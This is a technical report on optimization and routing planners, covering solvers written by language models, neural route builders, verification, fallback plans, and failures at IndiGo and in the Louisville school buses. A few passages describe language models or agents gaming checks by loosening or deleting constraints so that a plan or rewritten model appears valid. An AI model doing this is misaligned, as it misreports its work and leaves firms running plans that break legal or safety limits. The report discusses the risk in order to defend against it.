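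More recent models still struggle with large problems. In *FrontierOR*, the typical problem has about 40,000 decision variables and 18,000 constraints. After up to five rounds of fixing crashes, Claude Fable 5's programs ran on 99 per cent of the tasks, but they returned a feasible plan for only 69 per cent of the large cases. In 60 per cent of the large cases, the plan was also within 1 per cent of Gurobi's reference solution or better. GPT-5.6-Sol, released a month later, returned feasible plans for 34 per cent of the large cases. These failures include timeouts, which a dispatcher would notice.

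### Revising a program until its plans are feasible

Infeasible plans are easier to fix when a complete checker is available. On the 50 hardest FrontierOR tasks, researchers started with programs that produced feasible plans for 65 per cent of the test cases, then had GPT-5.6-Sol revise them using the checker's messages about broken constraints. With at most 20 candidate programs per task, the best of three revision methods raised the rate to 96 per cent on cases the model had not seen during revision. The checkers for these tasks contain all the constraints, because experts compared them with the original research papers.

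Revising a program can also break something that worked. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement*, studied nine kinds of problem, including vehicle routing and crew pairing, which combines flights into trips for airline crews. A language model wrote a program, tried it on a handful of small cases and revised it four times, using the error messages. With an existing method called HeuriGym, of the runs in which every plan was feasible at some point, only 40.0 per cent kept every plan feasible through the remaining revisions. In one run, a single large revision reduced the number of feasible plans from all five to none.

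The researchers therefore limited how much the model may change as more plans become feasible. At first it may replace the whole algorithm. Once every plan is feasible, it may adjust only numerical settings, and only for a specific reason. Nearly 70,000 failures in their tests fell into 53 patterns, so they also grouped the error messages and gave the model one example from each group or from the most important groups. With both controls, 92 to 94 per cent of the runs stayed feasible. Limiting the changes accounted for most of this result, since it kept 92.3 per cent of runs feasible even when the model received the full list of errors.

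The language models in these tests were older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger ones may break less. The same danger exists whenever a firm asks a language model to add a rule to a working planner. If the model rewrites the code for driver breaks while adding a low-emission zone, the new plans may comply with the zone but violate the driving-time law. The firm would need to rerun its old test cases after every change, including cases that are difficult only because of the break rule.

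### When no feasible route exists

Sometimes no plan can satisfy a request, and the right answer is to say so. A system that revises its programs automatically can easily get this wrong. Zhou and colleagues, for example, count a program as faulty if the solver finds no feasible plan. A correct program for an impossible request would then be counted as faulty, and the language model could clear the fault by loosening or deleting a constraint.

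*Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extended the Automatic Routing Solver to explain such cases. The language model still writes a checker and a scorer, but the search now minimizes both the length of the routes and the score for broken limits. It keeps a range of plans, from short routes that break the limits badly to longer ones that break them only slightly. It drops any plan that another plan beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.

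The language model then writes an analysis program that calculates, for each plan, how the limits would have to change to permit it. If a plan x breaks the limit a·x ≤ b, the simplest change is to raise b until

a·x = b + Δb.

The user receives Δb in words, for example "keep the factory open 15 minutes longer". Earlier methods suggested only the smallest change that would make the problem solvable, while the new one offers several options with different costs. In tests on 50 types of impossible routing problems, it gave more varied suggestions than other methods based on language models.

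Suppose that the dispatcher has one truck, which has to serve the yard and the factory. With the compulsory break, it reaches the factory at 12:15. Any of these changes would solve the problem:

- The factory accepts deliveries until 12:15.
- The truck leaves at 05:45.
- The driver takes a 30-minute break instead of a 45-minute one.
- The driver drives for five hours before the break instead of four and a half.

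All four lead to the same route with nine hours of driving. The first three change a limit by 15 minutes, so a scorer that counts minutes would rate them equally. The dispatcher can arrange the first by phone, and can agree on the second with the driver if the driver has had enough rest. The other two are illegal, and the dispatcher, driver and customer cannot permit them. The method by Li and colleagues converts all hard constraints into one score and has no separate category for laws.

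A suggestion to shorten the break is especially risky because it looks like the others, so a dispatcher in a hurry might accept it. The solver would then return a plan that satisfies every limit in its revised model. The search could instead require every plan to keep the legal limits and score only changes to limits that someone has the authority to change. Each suggestion should name that person. Some legal limits allow exceptions, such as driving ten hours on two days a week, but a language model given only the request can't determine whether the driver has already used them.

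Changing numbers can also miss the best solution, which here is to ask the yard to have its own staff unload the truck during the driver's break. This doesn't require relaxing any limit.

### New rules in plain words

The strongest argument for language models is that they accept rules in words, including combinations that no one has programmed before. Xiu and colleagues note that time windows, driver regulations and depot rules are often scattered across business documents and are laborious to translate by hand. The route-building networks for draft limits and time windows needed new training for each type of problem. The Automatic Routing Solver needs only a new description, and a programmer can read the code it writes, unlike a neural network's internal calculations.

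New combinations are also where the results get worse. The Automatic Routing Solver's success rate fell from 73.2 to 46.8 per cent when problems had more than three constraints. Closing times, vehicle capacity, driving limits, breaks and daily rests can easily give a haulage firm more than three on an ordinary day. Stronger models have improved on the early results, and feedback from a checker helps a great deal, but only with the rules the checker contains. Rules that people know but never wrote down may be missing from the checker too.

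If the language model writes a new program for every request, each program can contain a new silent error, so someone has to review them all. An expert can instead review a single program that the model writes for a set of rules, and the firm can then use it for thousands of requests. In LLMAP, people write the constraints and the language model only fills in the details of each request. A break rule written this way would apply even if the dispatcher never mentioned it.

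The drawback is that the firm again needs a person when a new kind of rule comes up. If the yard announces that it will accept trucks only in pairs, a system with fixed constraints cannot represent that rule. It should refuse the request, because a plan made without the rule would still look complete.

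## Checking every plan and keeping a fallback

When a planner refuses a request or returns an infeasible plan, the vans still have to leave in the morning. A firm therefore needs a checker to reject bad plans and a fallback, which is another method or a prepared plan to use when the first planner's plan fails the check or arrives too late. The fallback must be fast enough to replace every plan the checker rejects.

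### A solver that prints only verified plans

*A Hybrid Exact–Heuristic Solver for the Integrated Passenger and Parcel Transportation Problem* (Bùi and Nguyễn, 2026) describes an entry in a 2026 student contest that checks every plan and keeps a fallback. Each entry had five minutes to plan the work of a fleet of taxis that carry passengers and parcels, choosing which requests to accept, which taxi serves each one and in what order. Passengers go straight to their destination, but parcels can stay on board during other trips. The goal is to maximize revenue minus travel costs. The solver combines handmade heuristics with exact search and contains no trained model, but its safety measures would work the same way around a neural network.

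The search tries many small changes, so it needs a quick test for each. For every stop, the program stores the latest time at which the taxi can arrive without being late there or at any later stop. A detour causes no lateness at those stops if the taxi still arrives by that time. The program also reuses the results of earlier tests. A bug in either shortcut could let a late route through, so a verifier re-simulates every route from the start. It checks the arrival times, the loads, the order of pickups and deliveries and the direct passenger trips, and it recalculates the profit. Bùi and Nguyễn wrote the verifier separately from the search so that a bug in one isn't automatically in the other. The program prints only plans that pass.

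The second safeguard is a fallback plan made at the start. A greedy method builds it by adding the most profitable request, then the next most profitable, until no remaining request would increase the profit. The program prints this plan if the search finds nothing better that passes the verifier.

The third safeguard keeps the program within its 300-second limit. The main search stops after 270 seconds, and a final round of improvements takes at most eight more. The program checks the clock in every loop, but a single slow step could still overrun. If the program is still running at 290 seconds, a watchdog alarm interrupts it, prints the best verified plan and exits. The longest run in the official tests took 276.9 seconds, so the alarm never went off.

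These safeguards have gaps. The same two people interpreted the contest rules for both the search and the verifier, so both could contain the same misreading. Both also use the same travel times, so an invalid plan can pass if those times are wrong. The alarm is part of the program it watches, so if that program runs out of memory and crashes, the alarm fails too. A firm can avoid this by running the alarm as a separate program with its own copy of the reserve plan.

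The fallback plan is also easier to make here than in most firms, because the taxis may turn down any request. The greedy method can start from a plan that serves nobody, which earns nothing but breaks no rules, and add requests to it. A bus company can't start from an empty plan, because it has to run every trip in its timetable.

Because a verifier checks every plan at the end, the search can rely on assumptions that may not always hold. The program discards some routes on the assumption that a detour is never quicker than the direct drive, which it tests only on a random sample of places. If the assumption is sometimes wrong, the program may miss a good route, but it can't print an illegal one. The assumption also weakens any claim that a plan is the best possible. The exact part of the program proves only that its plan is the best among the routes on its list, and for large problems the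 program shortens that list first.

*Hybrid Classical-Quantum Optimization for CVRPTW* (2026) describes a delivery planner that also separates proposing routes from checking them. It reorders each vehicle's stops with quantum and quantum-inspired methods, not trained models. A validation pass then recalculates every arrival time, and it rejected the new routes for two vehicles. The pass also writes a report on each constraint, so that a human planner can see why a route failed. One infeasible route in the logs would have saved 13.8 kilometres, which would look attractive to anyone who saw only the distances.

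### Repairing a rejected plan

When a plan is rejected, a firm can ask the planner for another one or repair the one it has. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) compares these options for language models on seven types of optimization problem. LLMCoSolver, which relies on repeated attempts, returned feasible answers in 80 to 100 per cent of cases at the first attempt, depending on the problem. With eight attempts, it still reached only 94 per cent on one type. A method with a built-in repair step reached 100 per cent on all seven types with a single attempt.

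In *Optimizing Nursing Care Taxi Dispatch Leveraging Integer Linear Programming Solvers* (2026), a trained model plans taxi trips, but its mask checks only one step ahead, so the model can use more taxis than the firm has. If it does, the program deletes the surplus routes, giving priority to those with few passengers, and inserts their passengers into the remaining routes.

The draft-and-repair system CaR has a repair of this kind for fleets with limits on load, route length and delivery times. Bi and colleagues found that ignoring these limits while building routes made the routes shorter but left 1.1 per cent of problems with 50 customers unsolved. Rebuilding routes under a strict mask as a final step left none unsolved. The average gap rose from 0.22 to 0.46 per cent, perhaps partly because the first figure leaves out the unsolved problems.

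Rebuilding a plan always works when a fleet can send another vehicle, but no known quick repair always works for a single van with tight time windows.

### Proving that no legal plan exists

Anyone who has the rules can check that a plan is feasible, with no proof beyond the plan itself. This check doesn't show that the plan is the cheapest, and a much cheaper one may exist. *KAYROS* (2026), a report on a routing solver and its test problems, makes this distinction for the known routes that come with each problem.

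It is harder to show that no legal plan exists, because a failed search doesn't prove it. LKH-3 found no route for seven of the 10,000 hard problems with narrow time windows, although all of them have solutions. A proof has to rule out all possible plans at once, but it can be surprisingly short.

Suppose three pallets have to go to the north of a town and three to the south. Three drivers are on duty, and each van holds two pallets and can serve only one side. Together, the vans can carry six pallets, so the deliveries look feasible from total capacity alone. Let N be the number of vans going north and S the number going south.

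1. The northern vans need room for three pallets, so 2N ≥ 3.
2. Dividing by two gives N ≥ 1.5, and because N is a whole number, N ≥ 2.
3. The same steps for the south give S ≥ 2.
4. Adding the last two results gives N + S ≥ 4.
5. Only three drivers are on duty, so N + S ≤ 3.
6. Lines 4 and 5 together give 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible.

The dispatcher can check each line without knowing how anyone found the proof. A proof-logging solver writes down such steps while it searches, and a separate, much simpler program checks them. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes the rules of VeriPB, a widely used format for these logs. The rules include adding constraints, and dividing a constraint by a whole number and rounding up, as in the example.

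The same method can prove that a plan is the best. Once the solver has a plan with 14.5 hours of driving, it adds the constraint that driving time must be less than 14.5 hours. If it can then derive 0 ≥ 1, no better plan exists.

Such proofs are useful because even good solvers make mistakes. Most use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a certain number of digits, and accept tiny violations of a limit. Suppose a model lets a truck carry up to 100,000 × y kilograms, where y is 1 if the firm uses the truck and 0 if it doesn't. A solver that treats y = 0.00001 as zero could put a kilogram on a truck that the plan lists as unused and doesn't pay for.

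In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) tested proof logging on 1,786 optimization problems from many fields. The proofs exposed nine cases, across four of the problems, in which the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly reported a result as optimal. They also exposed four wrong results from a version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic, so avoiding rounding did not prevent every error.

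Logging proofs added 10.7 per cent to the typical running time, though it at least doubled the time for a tenth of the problems. Checking a proof typically took 5.88 times as long as solving the problem with logging. The checker finished 712 of the 741 proofs within its limit of ten hours each. Ihalainen and colleagues expect faster checkers soon. The version of the solver that relied on Gurobi solved 951 problems within an hour, more than the version that could log proofs.

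A proof of this kind is therefore most useful to a dispatcher when there is time to check it, for example before telling a customer that a contract can't be fulfilled. During the day, an unchecked result from an exact solver is usually enough reason to call in another driver.

These proofs, like the solver's proof for the truck plan without a break, cover only the constraints in the model. If one of the three vans actually holds three pallets, it can serve the north alone while the other two go south, so a legal plan exists after all. *PBLean* (2026) partly addresses this by also proving, in the proof-checking language Lean, that the translation into constraints is correct. Someone still has to state the original problem correctly, including how many pallets each van holds.

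### Checking a rewritten model

AI agents now also rewrite models to make them easier to solve, and dropping a constraint can make the new model look like an improvement. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, built a checker for this. The agent's work counts as correct if

- every feasible plan of the old model can be converted into a feasible plan of the new one that costs no more, and
- the same holds in the other direction.

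The two models then have the same lowest cost, and a plan from the new model can be converted back, but they don't need to allow exactly the same plans. In the researchers' example, goods have to pass through two links in a row, and opening each link costs money. The old model has a separate yes-or-no decision for each link, while the new one has a single decision for both. The new model therefore rules out opening just one link, which would only waste money.

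If a language model added a 14-hour driving limit to the truck example, the change would fail the first condition, because the best legal plan would have no counterpart in the new model. The checker would reject any certificate for the change.

RPX accepted a rewritten version of each of the 240 problems in a standard collection, the largest of which has more than a million variables. In a separate test, it rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates. The typical check took 0.312 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the certificate, which a person or program must supply with the new model. The guarantee covers only the rewriting, so if the old model lacks the rule about drivers' breaks, the new one may lack it too and still pass.

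### What can be guaranteed before a network runs

All of these checks apply to a finished plan or model. Before buying a neural planner, a firm might want to know that it will never return an infeasible plan. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test covers one input, while formal verification proves that the network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region. For a route builder, the region might be all problems with 100 stops that have a feasible route, and the proof would have to show that the network always finds one.

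Current tools cannot produce proofs of this kind for the routing networks in this report. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse a network's program code, including rounding, and found that the tools reached their upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), many other tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type. CaR's network has six layers, each with a part that uses 512 neurons per stop, or more than 300,000 in total for 100 stops. Part of the network also runs again for every stop when building a route.

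A proof of a planner's worst-case performance might not help a buyer much, even if it were possible. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, cite studies of networks that plan electricity production, which did well on average but whose worst cases were often orders of magnitude worse. A buyer who judged them only by the worst case would reject networks that nearly always do well. Training with penalties doesn't guarantee that a planner will stay within its limits either, as *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes for power grids.

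Statistical guarantees are easier to get. A firm tests the method on a sample of past problems and sets a threshold so that the method will succeed on a new problem with a probability of, say, at least 95 per cent. This works if the new problem comes from the same source as the sample. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) calculates what happens otherwise, for a rule that stops an exact solver once its plan is probably good enough. The guarantee becomes

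probability of success ≥ 1 − α − ρ,

where α is the error rate the firm accepted and ρ measures how far the new problems have drifted from the sample. With α = 5 per cent and ρ = 10 per cent, only 85 per cent remains. A firm can calculate ρ only if it knows how conditions have changed, and it usually doesn't.

A second weakness appears when a trained model replaces a constraint. As with predicted legality in column generation, the optimizer tends to pick cheap plans that the model wrongly accepts. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) shows that a guarantee for a random plan therefore does not carry over to the plan an optimizer returns. The paper's remedy is to calibrate the guarantee on a sample of the optimizer's decisions before deployment.

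The strongest guarantees come from ordinary code around the network. The perfect mask enforces draft limits and exact projection enforces linear loading limits, whatever the network proposes, as long as a permitted choice remains. Where no such code exists, a firm can check each plan as the network produces it. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes such monitoring as a complement to proofs made in advance, which are hard to obtain for large systems.

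Klamkin and colleagues use run-time checks to control cost as well. One network proposes how much each power station should produce, and a second predicts prices that give a lower bound on the cost, like the customer prices in the truck example. If the proposal costs at most 1 per cent more than the bound, it can't cost over 1 per cent more than the best plan, and the program accepts it. Otherwise a conventional solver takes over. On the largest grid, this was 925 times as fast as using the solver for every case. With a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, it was only 64 times as fast, because the solver took over more often.

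Power grids are an easier case than routing because a plan can overload a power line in the model and still count as feasible, with a high penalty. A valid lower bound for truck routes also requires fully solving the slow subproblem of column generation.

### How much work the fallback gets

The fallback must solve every problem for which the checker finds the plan infeasible, which can be a lot of work. In the tests of route builders with 100 stops and tight time windows, LKH-3 took 1.4 days to solve 10,000 problems, or about 12 seconds each. The table shows how long LKH-3 would take to solve only the problems each network failed on.

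| First planner | Problems left for LKH-3 | Time on 16 cores | Cores needed to finish in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP, trained on narrow windows | 462 | 93 minutes | 154 |
| PIP, trained on wide windows | 3,137 | 10.5 hours | 1,046 |
| CaR, trained on wide windows | 352 | 71 minutes | 118 |

The 12 seconds are an average for a machine that works on 16 problems at once. Bi and colleagues found in 2024 that LKH-3 takes about 3.2 minutes to solve a single hard problem. More cores let a firm solve more problems at once, but they don't shorten the wait for one van's plan. The last column is based on each core finishing three problems in ten minutes.

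The networks need only about 2.3 minutes for all 10,000 problems, while the fallback takes nearly all of the total time. Lowering the failure rate would therefore speed up the combined system much more than making the networks faster. If a share f of the plans fails, the combined system can be at most 1/f times as fast as LKH-3 alone, which is about 22 times for the first network and three times for the second.

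These figures assume that the failed problems are of average difficulty, but they are probably harder. At 100 stops, LKH-3 took an average of 49 seconds on problems with easy time windows and 3.2 minutes on hard ones. If the 462 failed problems took twice as long as the average, the fallback would need about three hours. It would also fail more often. In the worst case, all seven problems that LKH-3 could not solve would be among the 462, a failure rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 0.07 per cent.

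Starting the solver from the failed route can reduce its computing time. When LKH-3 started from the PIP-D network's routes in the earlier test, it must have solved about 97 per cent or more of the problems on which the network had failed, at about five seconds each. At that speed, 462 problems would take less than 40 minutes, even if solved one after another.

### Capacity, deadlines and a prepared plan

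A firm can work out what failure rate it can handle from the time it has before drivers need their routes. Suppose it takes orders until 22:00, sends out 10,000 routes at 6:00 and runs LKH-3 as the fallback on 16 cores. In those eight hours, LKH-3 can handle about 2,380 problems, or nearly 24 per cent of the routes. The firm could use the first or third network in the table, but the second fails too often. Since the networks finish within minutes, the firm would know soon after 22:00 how many routes had failed and could rent more computers. About 22 cores in total would be enough for the second network's failures.

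The firm should plan for the failure rate on a bad day, because failures aren't spread evenly over time. If many customers shorten their delivery hours before a holiday, the network may fail on many routes at once. If a road closes during the day and drivers are waiting, there may be no time to run the fallback.

For such cases, a firm needs a plan that it has already checked, such as yesterday's routes or a simple timetable with spare vehicles. This plan can also become infeasible, so the firm has to recheck it regularly against current orders, driver hours and road closures. *KAYROS* uses a similar check for its test problems. It builds routes that meet every deadline in free-flowing traffic, simulates them under six traffic scenarios, and extends the deadline where congestion makes a route late. A firm can run the same simulation, but it would have to ask the customer before extending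 a deadline.

The choice of fallback matters too. The draft-limit tests showed that running the same network again helps little. Bùi and Nguyễn also tried replacing the heuristic they use for large problems with an exact search over a shortened list of routes, and the total score fell by 3.1 per cent. Six of the eight affected runs ended 51 to 153 seconds early, probably because the exact search had solved its smaller problem.

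If no method finds a legal plan in time, the firm has to drop some work. In the taxi contest, the program can choose what to drop, since rejecting a request loses only its revenue. At a haulage firm, people need to decide beforehand which deliveries can wait and which, such as medicines, can't. Dropping work is the last resort because someone goes without a delivery, but it is still better than a plan that requires a driver to exceed the legal hours.

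### IndiGo in December 2025

IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights when its crew rosters no longer worked. India had introduced stricter limits on pilots' duty hours to prevent fatigue. The civil aviation minister told Parliament that the first phase began on 1 July 2025 and the second on 1 November (Naidu, 2025, *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*). IndiGo had assured the authorities that it would comply and was ready for its winter schedule. It operated only 706 flights on 5 December, but was back to more than 1,800 a day by the time of the minister's statement.

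*IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports the regulator's findings. According to the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between 3 and 5 December, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. A four-member committee blamed excessive optimization, poor preparation for the new rules, weak management and "deficiencies in system software support". No source found so far shows that the rostering software was a learned system.

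The rosters were designed to use crews for as long as the rules allowed and left little room to recover from delays. They also relied heavily on flying crews as passengers to where their next flight started and on swapping aircraft between flights. A delay to one flight could then leave another without a crew or a plane.

A roster that fully uses every crew can't absorb a tighter limit on working time. Suppose an airline needs 1,000 crew-days of work a week and has 200 crews that may each work five days, which is just enough. If a new rule cuts the limit to an average of four and a half days, the same crews can cover only 900 crew-days, leaving a tenth of the work without a crew. The airline would need 23 more crews or a smaller schedule, and it can't arrange either overnight. IndiGo, however, knew the dates of the new rules in advance.

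IndiGo's fallback could have been a smaller winter schedule that met the new duty limits, with reserve crews to absorb delays. After the disruption, the government ordered the airline to add reserve crews. The regulator also temporarily exempted it from some of the limits. An airline can't rely on an exemption as its fallback because only the regulator can grant one, and this one allowed longer duties by loosening rules meant to prevent fatigue.

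In January 2026, the regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees. Most of this, 204 million, was a penalty of three million rupees a day for failing to comply with the new limits over the 68 days from 5 December to 10 February. The regulator also required a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it will release in stages as it certifies reforms to management, crew planning, digital systems and board oversight. It cautioned the chief executive and ordered the airline to relieve the head of its operations control centre of his duties. IndiGo's board said it would act on the orders and had been reviewing the airline's internal processes since the disruption. The ministry also ordered an inquiry into the regulator's own systems.

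## The Louisville school bus plan of 2023

The school bus plan for Jefferson County, Kentucky, which includes Louisville, failed on its first day, 9 August 2023. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* that buses never came for some children in the morning, and others got home at nearly 10 pm. The district closed its schools to rework the plan, and pupils missed more than a week of classes.

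The district had too few drivers. Its superintendent, Marty Pollio, said it could staff 950 routes a few years earlier but now had fewer than 600 drivers. The district hired AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company with roots at MIT, to design new school start times and bus routes that would need fewer buses.

AlphaRoute advertised its mathematical models and machine learning, and a local bus driver blamed artificial intelligence for the routes. In WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*, the company says that AI "has not once been a part of our work" with the district. As far as anyone knows, the software was conventional optimization, not a learned planner. The case still matters for learned planners because they depend on the same kinds of data from the same kinds of people.

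The fullest account is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an independent audit published in March 2024 and paid for by the district. The auditors held 101 interviews, surveyed school principals and examined the buses' GPS records.

### Runs and tiers

A run is one bus trip that takes pupils to school or home. A tier is a group of schools with the same start time. If some schools start at 7:40 and others at 8:40, one bus and one driver can do a run for each tier, so with more tiers, fewer buses are needed.

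Jefferson County had two main tiers of school start times until 2023, and most drivers did two runs each morning and two each afternoon. The new plan had three main tiers, at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, and six smaller ones. By January 2024, 382 of the 554 morning buses did three or more runs, and 324 of the 564 afternoon buses did four or more.

With more runs, a delay early in the morning affects more schools. If Lₖ is how many minutes behind schedule a bus finishes run k, then

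Lₖ = max(0, Lₖ₋₁ − sₖ) + eₖ,

where eₖ is how much longer the run takes than planned and sₖ is the slack before it, the spare time in which the bus can catch up. A bus without slack carries every delay into all its later runs.

### How the loading times halved

AlphaRoute asked the district for its limits and assumptions in a spreadsheet. AlphaRoute later added its own notes, and several of its figures differed from the district's answers.

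| | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time at a school before the next run | Probably 5 to 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the afternoon bell | Ideally 15 to 20 minutes, though some buses could come later | 0 minutes |

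The question marks are the district's, and the auditors thought they probably meant that its representative did not know the current figures. The auditors do not explain why AlphaRoute noted lower figures, but they point out that the changes made it easier to plan with few buses and harder to drive the routes on time.

Suppose a run has 20 stops and 40 pupils. With the district's figures, loading takes

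20 × 60 + 40 × 10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

With AlphaRoute's figures, it takes

20 × 30 + 40 × 5 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If the district's figures are right, each such run takes about 13 minutes longer than planned. The table shows a bus with three of these runs, each of which is scheduled to reach its school five minutes before the bell.

| Run | Behind schedule, no slack | After the bell, no slack | After the bell, 5 minutes of slack between runs |
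|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 27 minutes | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 40 minutes | 35 minutes | 25 minutes |

A checker that used AlphaRoute's figures would accept all three runs, so this is a case of wrong input. The shorter arrival margin made the problem worse, because a bus that aimed to arrive 15 minutes before the bell would still have finished its first run on time.

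Twenty stops is a busy run, and the average effect was smaller. The plan had 33,363 stops, counting morning and afternoon, and drivers counted about 51,000 pupils on an ordinary morning that December. The gap between the two sets of loading figures comes to about 420 hours a day across the plan's 567 buses. That is 44 minutes per bus, or 22 minutes each morning and each afternoon.

Nobody has published measurements showing which figures were more accurate. When reporters from Louisville Public Media (2023) drove a route and allowed 33 seconds per stop, they fell further and further behind. They also followed a driver who had no pupils on board and usually paused for only 5 to 10 seconds, but small delays still added up as rush hour approached, so loading time was not the only problem.

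Pollio also told Spectrum News 13 (2023) that the software assumed a fixed number of minutes between stops, although a driver may have to wait ten minutes for a parent or take a child back to school. AlphaRoute's spreadsheet had no question about pupils in wheelchairs, who take much longer to board.

### What the GPS records show

The auditors compared the recorded arrival times on 9 August with the school bells.

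| Morning start time | Buses that arrived after the bell (%) | Afternoon dismissal | Buses that arrived more than 45 minutes after dismissal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 45 | 2:20 | 2 |
| 8:40 | 74 | 3:20 | 35 |
| 9:40 | 82 | 4:20 | 28 |
| All tiers | 68 | All tiers | 16 |

The morning figures fit the idea that delays built up from run to run, but almost half the buses were already late for the earliest schools, before a delay could carry over from an earlier run. About a tenth of the morning arrivals are missing from the records, and some recorded times may be wrong because the district had not set up the software's school boundaries properly.

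The pattern lasted beyond the first day of school, when buses often run late. In a survey in December and early January, 56 per cent of principals at the earliest schools said that their last morning bus arrived by the bell, compared with none at schools that started at 9:40 or later.

Some of the lateness was built into the plan. In about a quarter of cases, it sent a bus to two or more schools with the same start time. In the afternoon, the bus can't be at all of them at dismissal, so some pupils have to wait. The district had allowed buses to come up to 40 minutes after dismissal in some versions of the plan. Some of its staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use this only in exceptional cases, but the company's draft treated it as generally acceptable. If they remembered correctly, the draft left out a rule that the district had given the company.

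The plan also changed the drivers' work in ways that made delays more likely. In earlier years, the afternoon run was normally the morning run in reverse. The auditors estimated that this was no longer true of 80 to 90 per cent of the routes, so drivers on those routes had to learn a different way for the afternoon. The directions for a route grew from about 12 pages to more than 30. AlphaRoute had expected separate morning and afternoon runs to reduce the number of buses by a tenth, but the district's buses drove 45 per cent more miles in December 2023 than a year earlier. Part of that increase may come from other changes, such as the new rules on school choice.

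### Unsafe stops and missing pupils

Prismatic Services also found stops that no experienced bus planner would have chosen. To reach one stop, two pupils would have had to cross Bardstown Road, a large road with no crosswalk at that point. Other pupils would have had to walk through a commercial area with an incomplete pavement. Some directions required drivers to turn round in the middle of a street, or to take a road that a bus could leave only by reversing.

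These routes may have been acceptable under the software's rules, because a stop can be within the walking limit even if students must cross a busy road to reach it. In its spreadsheet, AlphaRoute asked for the longest permitted walk but not for safe crossings or the distance between stops, although the two sides may have discussed these elsewhere. If a rule about crossings never reached the model, any checker built from the same spreadsheet would lack it too. People would have left out the rule here, but the effect is the same as when a language model omits one while translating a request.

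Wrong inputs caused similar problems. The plan appears to have treated some day-care centres as ordinary home addresses, from which children can walk to a stop. One principal reported that a bus left 40 children half a mile from their day-care centre.

The auditors concluded that the plan had also left out some pupils. About 1,500 of them were children the district had let stay at their old schools after it redrew the boundaries. Two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois, were almost entirely missing, and so were stops for pupils with special needs at five others.

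### The dispute over 5,000 stops

AlphaRoute blamed the delays mainly on changes the district had made after receiving the plan. The district had added about 5,000 stops without properly adjusting the times, so buses with new stops kept their old timetables, including the start times of their later runs. The company also pointed to the driver shortage. Pollio agreed that his staff had not added enough time for the new stops. He said, "We do not have room for error now," and took responsibility.

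The new stops would add only about four minutes of stopping a day for each bus, using AlphaRoute's own figure of 30 seconds per stop. The detours to reach them probably mattered more, adding another 18 minutes a day if each took two minutes. That is still less than the 44 minutes that might be missing from the loading times, but a run that gained several stops would be delayed far more than the average one.

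Prismatic Services argued that the district had to add many of the stops because the plan was incomplete. Its estimates for the gaps add up to 5,018 stops, almost exactly the number added. The match is less convincing than it looks because neither AlphaRoute nor the district could say how many stops the district had added for each reason, and the largest estimate, 3,000 stops for the 1,500 pupils at their old schools, assumes that no two of these pupils could share a stop.

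AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, rejected much of the audit in an interview with Louisville Public Media. He said the company had built complete routes for both schools, and that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a morning or afternoon stop. According to the auditors, the district expected routes in March and May and received the final ones only around 17 July, but Hanlon said AlphaRoute had delivered a finished plan in May. He said the district then asked for another plan based on new data, which it didn't send until mid-June. Emails show that the district did send files for a "final scenario" on 13 June.

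He also accused Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest, because it advises other school districts on bus routes. Its founder, Tatia Prieto, replied that the company sells neither algorithms nor routing software. According to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board*, she stood by the findings and said that the files from May were incomplete and meant only to show where the stops were.

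In a separate response, reported in Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*, the district's managers agreed with all but one of the recommendations but accused Prieto of misleading the school board in her presentation. For example, they disputed her comparison of the district with one in Maryland that operates with fewer drivers.

The two sides therefore disagree about who caused the gaps in the plan and how large they were, but agree that the timetable used on 9 August contained false times.

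### Warnings before the first day

Several days before school started, the district's leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When principals first saw their routes, 77 per cent had many concerns, and nearly all who had concerns reported them. One school's leaders noticed that some buses would not come until more than an hour after dismissal. The central office's answer was, in effect, to wait and see what happened on the first day.

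The people who knew the roads best had little say in the plan. The head of the transport department asked to join the planning and was refused. His route coordinators first saw the plan properly in mid-July, then worked 35 days straight to repair it, mostly by hand. John Stovall, president of the drivers' union, told Louisville Public Media (2023) that drivers had warned officials too, although he thought nobody had expected it to go so badly.

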